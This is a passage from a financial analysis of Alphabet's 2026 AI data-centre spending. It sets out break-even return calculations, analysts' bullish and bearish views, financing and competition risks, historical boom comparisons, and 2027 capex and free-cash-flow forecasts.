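| July | $695 billion | $870 billion |
| October | $723 billion | $993 billion |
| November | not given | $1.04 trillion |

The last two rows are averages of analysts' forecasts, and the November figure comes from 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). In the same November report, Wood said the spending race might peak in 2026 or at least pause. The 2027 forecasts and Alphabet's own plans are for further increases, but the outcome won't be known until the companies report their 2027 spending.

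On 24 July, Wood said that investors' doubts about returns could intensify during the earnings season. Alphabet's shares had already fallen the day before ANI reported his forecast. The doubts did intensify, as Meta's shares also fell after its results on 29 July.

His warning about credit has held up better, although investors have kept lending. In early November, AI companies making very large bond sales had to offer about 0.18 percentage points more than the yield on existing bonds, compared with less than 0.07 for other borrowers, according to Goldman. The five hyperscalers still sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week, including Microsoft's first dollar bonds since 2017. Goldman thought some of them were borrowing early for 2027 because they feared that lenders might become less willing.

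The boom has not ended, so Wood's prediction that investors will end it remains open. The prediction would gain support if a hyperscaler cut its spending plans after a failed bond sale or a long fall in its share price. If the company cut them because customers wanted less computing, Wood would be right about the end of the boom but wrong about the cause. Alphabet's fourth-quarter results will be one of the next tests.

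Wood gave no date for the "massive capital destruction". Confirming the prediction would require the data centres to earn less than they cost over several years, and most of those that Alphabet paid for in 2026 have barely begun operating.

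## Bearish and bullish analyses of the return on the spending

### What $200 billion has to earn

Nobody knows yet what the data centres that Alphabet paid for in 2026 will earn, but we can calculate what they need to earn. The formula is the one banks use to set the payments on a loan. If equipment lasts n years and investors want a yearly return of r, it has to bring in this amount every year:

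yearly cash profit = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Cash profit here means income after running costs such as electricity, but before depreciation, interest and tax.

Suppose again that Alphabet spends $200 billion, with $120 billion going to servers that last six years and $80 billion to other assets that last 20. For a 10% return, the servers have to bring in $27.6 billion a year and the other assets $9.4 billion, or about $37 billion together.

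| Servers last | For a 5% return | For a 10% return | For a 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $40 billion | $47 billion | $55 billion |
| 6 years | $30 billion | $37 billion | $44 billion |
| 8 years | $25 billion | $32 billion | $40 billion |

A return of 5% would barely cover the interest on Alphabet's dollar bonds. At a 10% return, shortening the servers' life by two years would cost $10 billion a year, more than it would take to raise the return to 15%.

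The formula assumes that everything starts earning at once and that income stays level. A one-year delay raises the $37 billion to about $41 billion. If income from the servers falls by 20% a year, the equipment has to bring in $52 billion in its first year.

Cloud's annualized operating income in the third quarter was $30 billion higher than a year earlier. One year's spending requires a return of $37 billion a year before depreciation. Operating income is measured after depreciation, so the fair comparison is with $37 billion minus $24 billion of depreciation, or $13 billion. (This is only 6.5% of $200 billion, but Alphabet recovers part of its money each year, so its average investment is much smaller.) On this measure, Cloud's profit grew by more than twice the required amount.

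The comparison is rough, though. Search and the Gemini app use the same machines, so Cloud doesn't have to earn the whole $13 billion. But most of Cloud's growth came from equipment Alphabet bought before 2026, when it was spending less than half as much.

The return can also be estimated per gigawatt of data-centre power. S&P Global (2026) put the capital cost of a large data centre at $25–30 billion per gigawatt. With the same mix of assets, each gigawatt would have to earn $4.6–5.5 billion a year after running costs to give a 10% return. In June, Morgan Stanley's forecasts for Google Cloud implied about $14 billion of extra revenue for each gigawatt added in 2027, according to the Miami Herald. Alphabet would reach the 10% return if it kept 33–40% of that revenue after running costs. Morgan Stanley thought $25 billion per gigawatt was possible with strong demand for new AI tools, in which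 case Alphabet would need to keep only 18–22%.

A business with a 36% margin after depreciation seems able to clear both hurdles. But the cost estimate dates from September 2025, and components have become more expensive since then. Cloud's revenue also includes sales of software that uses little power, so its revenue per gigawatt is higher than it would be from renting out chips alone.

The Miami Herald reported an estimate that Google's lease from SpaceX covers about 220 megawatts. At $920 million a month, Google is paying about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, more than three times what Morgan Stanley's forecasts implied it would earn per gigawatt. Alphabet's own new data centres would be extremely profitable at that price, but a price caused by a shortage is unlikely to last for six years.

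### Financing costs and competition

On the evening of the July results, Thomas Monteiro of the financial site Investing.com told SiliconANGLE that Alphabet was now a regular borrower, so its returns on AI would have to "clear a funding cost that keeps moving higher". Oppenheimer's analysts also cited higher financing costs, along with lower margins in Google's services, when they cut their target price from $445 to $400, according to Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Alphabet (GOOGL) post-earnings*.

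Monteiro is right about the direction of the effect, but it is small. Raising the required return from 10% to 11% adds about $1.5 billion to the $37 billion that Alphabet needs each year. Monteiro thought the spending was turning into fast-growing, profitable revenue, but he questioned whether returns could keep growing faster than the cost of financing them.

Laura Martin of the investment bank Needham said the shares might stay under pressure because of higher capital spending, negative free cash flow, fast-rising expenses and commitments to other companies. In her note, quoted in Benzinga's *Alphabet AI Bill Steals Spotlight From Blockbuster Q2 Earnings*, she also argued that Alphabet could not keep investors or talent unless its share price rose. A lower share price could add to costs because Alphabet pays its staff partly in shares. If the price falls by 20%, it has to grant 25% more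 shares to pay them the same amount.

Martin was right about the share price, but the shares can fall even if the data centres earn a good return. Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt Securities described a more direct threat to the return, writing that Cloud had "outsized exposure" to a part of the AI industry that was becoming much more competitive than once expected.

Competition matters so much because most of a data centre's costs stay the same when prices fall. A gigawatt that brings in $14 billion a year and costs a hypothetical $8.4 billion to run makes a cash profit of $5.6 billion, just enough to break even. If prices fall by 10%, revenue drops to $12.6 billion and cash profit to $4.2 billion, which is below break-even even at the low end of the cost estimate.

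Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets asked in July whether AI revenue could grow faster than "capital expenditure, depreciation and operating costs", BNN Bloomberg reported. In the third quarter, Cloud's revenue grew by 103%, more slowly than Alphabet's capital spending (114%) but faster than its depreciation (49%). Depreciation will grow faster as the new data centres open.

### Whether the spending only protects Search

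Another bearish argument is that Alphabet has to spend heavily on AI just to keep its current profit. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said after the October results that investors worried about AI "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating" (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) collected several other criticisms. Nick Jones of BNP Paribas described a fear that AI agents would do people's browsing and shopping for them, so fewer people would see advertisements. Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion wrote that the cash burn was harder to justify "without monetization or the core business growing to compensate for it". His complaint fits Search much better than Cloud, which had just doubled its sales. But even Cloud's growth disappointed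 some people, as Bernstein's Mark Shmulik said that institutional investors had hoped for more than 115%.

Alphabet told investors that searches in AI Mode, its chatbot-style version of Search, are on average three times as long as ordinary ones and bring in less money for now. That could explain why revenue growth slowed even though people were searching more.

According to 张 in *看了财报后，高盛、摩根大通双双下调谷歌目标价*, Goldman Sachs pointed to causes that have little to do with AI. The World Cup had ended, and some Asian retailers had cut their advertising after the European Union abolished a tax exemption for cheap imports. Alphabet blamed exchange rates and the comparison with a strong quarter a year earlier. Both will also affect the fourth quarter, so another weak result would not settle the argument over the return on the spending.

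Spending that only protects existing profit can still be a good investment. Google Services earned $39.2 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $157 billion. If it would lose 25% of that to chatbots unless Alphabet bought new AI equipment, preventing the loss would be worth about $39 billion a year, more than the $37 billion that the 2026 spending has to earn.

However, this argument works only for a year or two of spending at this rate. If Alphabet spent $200 billion every year for six years, the equipment would have to bring in about $222 billion a year, more than all of Google Services earns now, so most of the return would have to come from new business.

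### What the optimists assume

Brokers became less optimistic about Alphabet's shares in 2026, but very few became pessimistic. After the July results, Newsquawk listed price targets from seven brokers, ranging from $400 at Oppenheimer and Morgan Stanley to $475 at Pivotal Research, and all seven still rated the shares positively. In October, Goldman cut its target from $435 to $385 and JPMorgan from $425 to $375. Citi cut its target from $447 to $375, citing greater uncertainty, but kept its buy rating, according to 金融界's *大行评级｜花旗：降Alphabet目标价至375美元，整体不确定性上升* (2026).

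The brokers cut their targets by 11–16%, close to the 12.6% fall in the shares. They may just have been following the market, so their targets add little to what the share price already shows. Their methods are more useful because they show how each broker treats the cost of the data centres.

Barclays made the largest changes to its spending forecasts in July. 董, in *训练Gemini 4太烧钱！巴克莱测算：谷歌将连续两年自由现金流为负*, reported that Barclays raised its capex forecast from $256 billion to $350 billion for 2027, and from $327 billion to $500 billion for 2028. Barclays attributed the increase to training Gemini 4, Google's next large model. The increases total $267 billion, or about $22 a share, yet Barclays raised its target price by $20, to $425.

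Part of the explanation is that Barclays also raised its forecasts of 2027 revenue and operating profit by 5%. Its valuation method may explain the rest. Barclays averages 25 times earnings per share and 15 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). EBITDA excludes the cost of building a data centre, and earnings reflect it only gradually, so a target calculated this way will hardly fall when Alphabet spends more, even if the money is wasted.

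Goldman's method is stricter. It bases half of its price target on a multiple of operating income, which is measured after depreciation, and half on future free cash flow minus stock-based compensation. In October it lowered the multiple from 26 to 24.

Morningstar kept its fair value estimate for Alphabet at $433 in July, 36% above the next day's closing price. It expected growth to accelerate in 2027 as sales of AI hardware picked up. It rates Alphabet "wide-moat", its term for a company whose competitive advantages should last for decades.

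Morningstar's estimate could prove right even if the new data centres earn a poor return, because hardware sales bring in profit without using the equipment in the $200 billion. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of a lasting advantage, since Alphabet would have to keep earning high profits long after it had replaced its 2026 servers.

After the October results, Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives wrote that Cloud's growth mattered more than a weaker figure for Search. Gerut reported that Luke Lango thought Alphabet had a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a shortage of demand. Ives's claim depends on Search's profit holding up. Services still earns three and a half times as much as Cloud, so a 10% fall in Services' profit would offset about half of Cloud's gain over the past year.

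The optimists have a good recent record on Cloud's profits. Before the July results, analysts' forecasts for its second-quarter margin ranged from 11% to 35% (Otto, 2026, *Alphabet earnings preview*). The actual margin was 35.6%, above the highest forecast. Kataria reported that analysts then raised their forecasts of Cloud's 2026 operating income by 15.5%, about twice as much as their forecasts of Alphabet's capex.

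On Alphabet's July call, Pichai justified his optimism about the return on invested capital by saying that AI agents could soon do much more for consumers and that businesses were "barely scratching the early stages" of what was possible. Both claims are about the size of the opportunity and don't show how much of it Alphabet will capture or at what cost. Pichai also said the "extraordinary returns" depended on executing well.

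### Spending has been growing faster than cash

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the combined capital spending and operating cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It fitted constant growth rates to quarterly figures from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

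The group's free cash flow turned negative in that quarter, as Epoch AI had forecast. For Alphabet alone, Epoch AI expected free cash flow to turn negative around the first quarter of 2027. It did so three quarters earlier, partly because Alphabet built up its inventory of TPU systems, which a trend fitted to earlier years could not have included.

At these growth rates, spending as a share of cash flow rises by 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38). Companies that spent all their cash flow in 2026 would spend 138% of their cash flow in 2027 and about 190% in 2028. They would need to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to pay for the excess.

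Analysts did not expect spending to keep growing at that pace. In July, they forecast that the hyperscalers' capex would rise from $384 billion in 2025 to $682 billion in 2026 and $878 billion in 2027, according to *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026). Growth would slow from 78% to 29%, which is not much faster than cash flow. But analysts have kept raising these forecasts, so the slowdown may not come when expected.

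Epoch AI noted that its analysis is a simple extrapolation and doesn't estimate how much cash the new data centres will generate. Optimists expect that cash to close the gap. Murthy Grandhi of the research company GlobalData expects 2027 to be a "critical test of AI economics" (Gibson, 2026, *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*).

### What AI's customers gain

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. By the break-even formula, the $1.56 trillion that analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend in 2026 and 2027 has to bring in about $290 billion a year in cash profit. If the companies keep half of their extra revenue after running costs, customers have to pay them an additional $580 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter.

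Alphabet's best evidence that its customers benefit comes from advertising, where businesses can measure results. In July it said that advertisers using its AI-powered campaigns got on average 15% more sales or other results from Search, at a similar return on their advertising spending. If a shop that spends $100,000 on advertisements and sells $500,000 of goods increased its sales to $575,000 at the same return, it would spend $115,000 on advertisements, and Google's revenue from the shop would also rise by 15%.

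Half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max, one of these products. But the 15% figure is Alphabet's own average, and businesses that try new tools early may be better at advertising anyway. Some of the extra spending may also come out of the same businesses' budgets for YouTube or other Google campaigns. Google Services' revenue grew by 15% in the second quarter, and these products may have contributed to that growth, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

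The evidence from other businesses is mostly about how much AI they use rather than what they gain from it. Alphabet said that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year and that it was winning new customers more than twice as fast as a year earlier. This shows that many companies think AI is worth trying on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE reported in July that businesses were cracking down on rising token costs.

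Google is also a large user of its own AI. Pichai said that one team working on the Chrome browser expected to finish a two-year project in three months, and AI agents were handling 75% of advertisers' support queries. If such savings were common across the company, its costs should eventually grow more slowly. That hadn't yet happened in the second quarter, when spending rose by 32% on research and development and by 18% on sales and marketing, while revenue rose by 24%. Alphabet was also hiring and buying equipment, which could hide savings from AI.

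### Railways and telecoms

Investors often compare the AI boom with the British railway boom of the 1840s and the American telecom boom of the late 1990s. In both, companies built more than customers were ready to pay for, and many shareholders lost heavily. The railways and fibre-optic cables still stayed useful to the public for decades.

AI equipment will probably leave behind less lasting value than telecom infrastructure. The online reference Longterm Wiki puts the replacement cycle at three to five years for AI chips and 15 to 20 years for telecom infrastructure. The chip figure is at the pessimistic end of estimates, but even a six-year cycle would be much shorter than telecom's.

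Building too early costs much more when equipment has a short life. Suppose $10 billion of equipment stands idle for its first three years and the owner still wants a 10% return over the equipment's whole life.

| Equipment | Needed each year if busy from the start | Needed each year after three idle years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable lasting 20 years | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 41% |
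| Servers lasting 6 years | $2.3 billion | $5.4 billion | 133% |

A telecom company that built three years too early could hope to recover if it survived, but the owner of idle servers would have to more than double its prices just as newer chips arrived. However, about 40% of Alphabet's technical spending goes on buildings and networks. The buildings and their power connections are more like railways, because they could serve later generations of chips.

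Alphabet's finances are much safer than those of the earlier builders. Many telecom companies borrowed heavily before they had much profit, and WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Alphabet's operating cash flow covered 96% of its capital spending in the first nine months of 2026. The risk is greater among its customers. In the railway boom, investors could buy shares with a small deposit and a promise to pay the rest later, and many struggled to pay when the companies asked for it. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments are similar in that they are also promises to pay later.

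The clearest difference so far between the telecom companies' spending and Alphabet's is in unused capacity. Telecom companies laid large amounts of fibre that carried no traffic for years, while Alphabet is renting chips at very high prices because it cannot open data centres quickly enough. Longterm Wiki argues that telecom companies at least had established ways of charging for use, but Google Cloud has them too. Alphabet could still end up with unused capacity, because all the hyperscalers are responding to the same shortage and much of what they have ordered has yet to arrive.

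### Forecasts for 2027

Alphabet has given no figure for its capex in 2027, so all the forecasts below are outside estimates.

| Forecast | Published | Alphabet's capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, reported by Otto | July, before the results | $263 billion |
| Several analysts, reported by Pepperstone | July, before the results | $308 billion |
| Guggenheim | July, after the results | nearly $350 billion |
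| Barclays | July, after the results | $350 billion |
| Figure reported by Gerut | October | $300 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | October | $350 billion |

Goldman expects free cash flow of −$12.6 billion in 2026 and −$40.6 billion in 2027. With capex of $203 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2027, this forecast implies that operating cash flow will rise 63%, from about $190 billion to $310 billion. Operating cash flow rose 13% in the first nine months of 2026.

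The next table starts from Goldman's $190 billion and shows free cash flow in 2027 with slower growth or lower spending.

| Growth in operating cash flow | Capex of $300 billion | Capex of $350 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$81 billion | −$131 billion |
| 40% | −$33 billion | −$83 billion |
| 63% | +$10 billion | −$40 billion |

董's account of the Barclays forecast puts free cash flow at −$6.5 billion and −$135.2 billion, apparently for 2027 and 2028. Those figures would require operating cash flow to reach $344 billion in 2027 and then grow by only 6% in 2028. Growth would be much smoother if the figures were for 2026 and 2027, so the article may have the years wrong. If so, Barclays expects a far larger cash shortfall in 2027 than Goldman does.

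Goldman also expects earnings of $15.01 a share in 2027. Excluding investment losses, Alphabet earned $2.67 a share in the third quarter, or $10.68 at a yearly rate. Unless Goldman is counting on new investment gains, earnings would have to rise by about 40% while depreciation and amortisation nearly doubled to $75 billion. That depreciation figure is probably too high, since it is about what Alphabet would record if all its new equipment went into use as soon as it was paid for. Slower construction would reduce the charge but also delay the revenue.

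Optimists and pessimists can agree that free cash flow will be negative in 2027. A shortfall of $40.6 billion is only about $3.30 a share, so the valuations depend mainly on later years. Goldman's $385 valuation makes sense if Cloud keeps its margin as it grows, Search keeps its profit, and spending eventually levels off. The bearish case holds if any one of these conditions fails badly.

Spending may not level off soon. If Barclays's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are right, Alphabet will spend about $1.05 trillion from 2026 through 2028. To earn a 10% return, that equipment would have to bring in about $194 billion a year before depreciation, almost exactly the annual rate at which the whole company was earning before depreciation in the third quarter of 2026.
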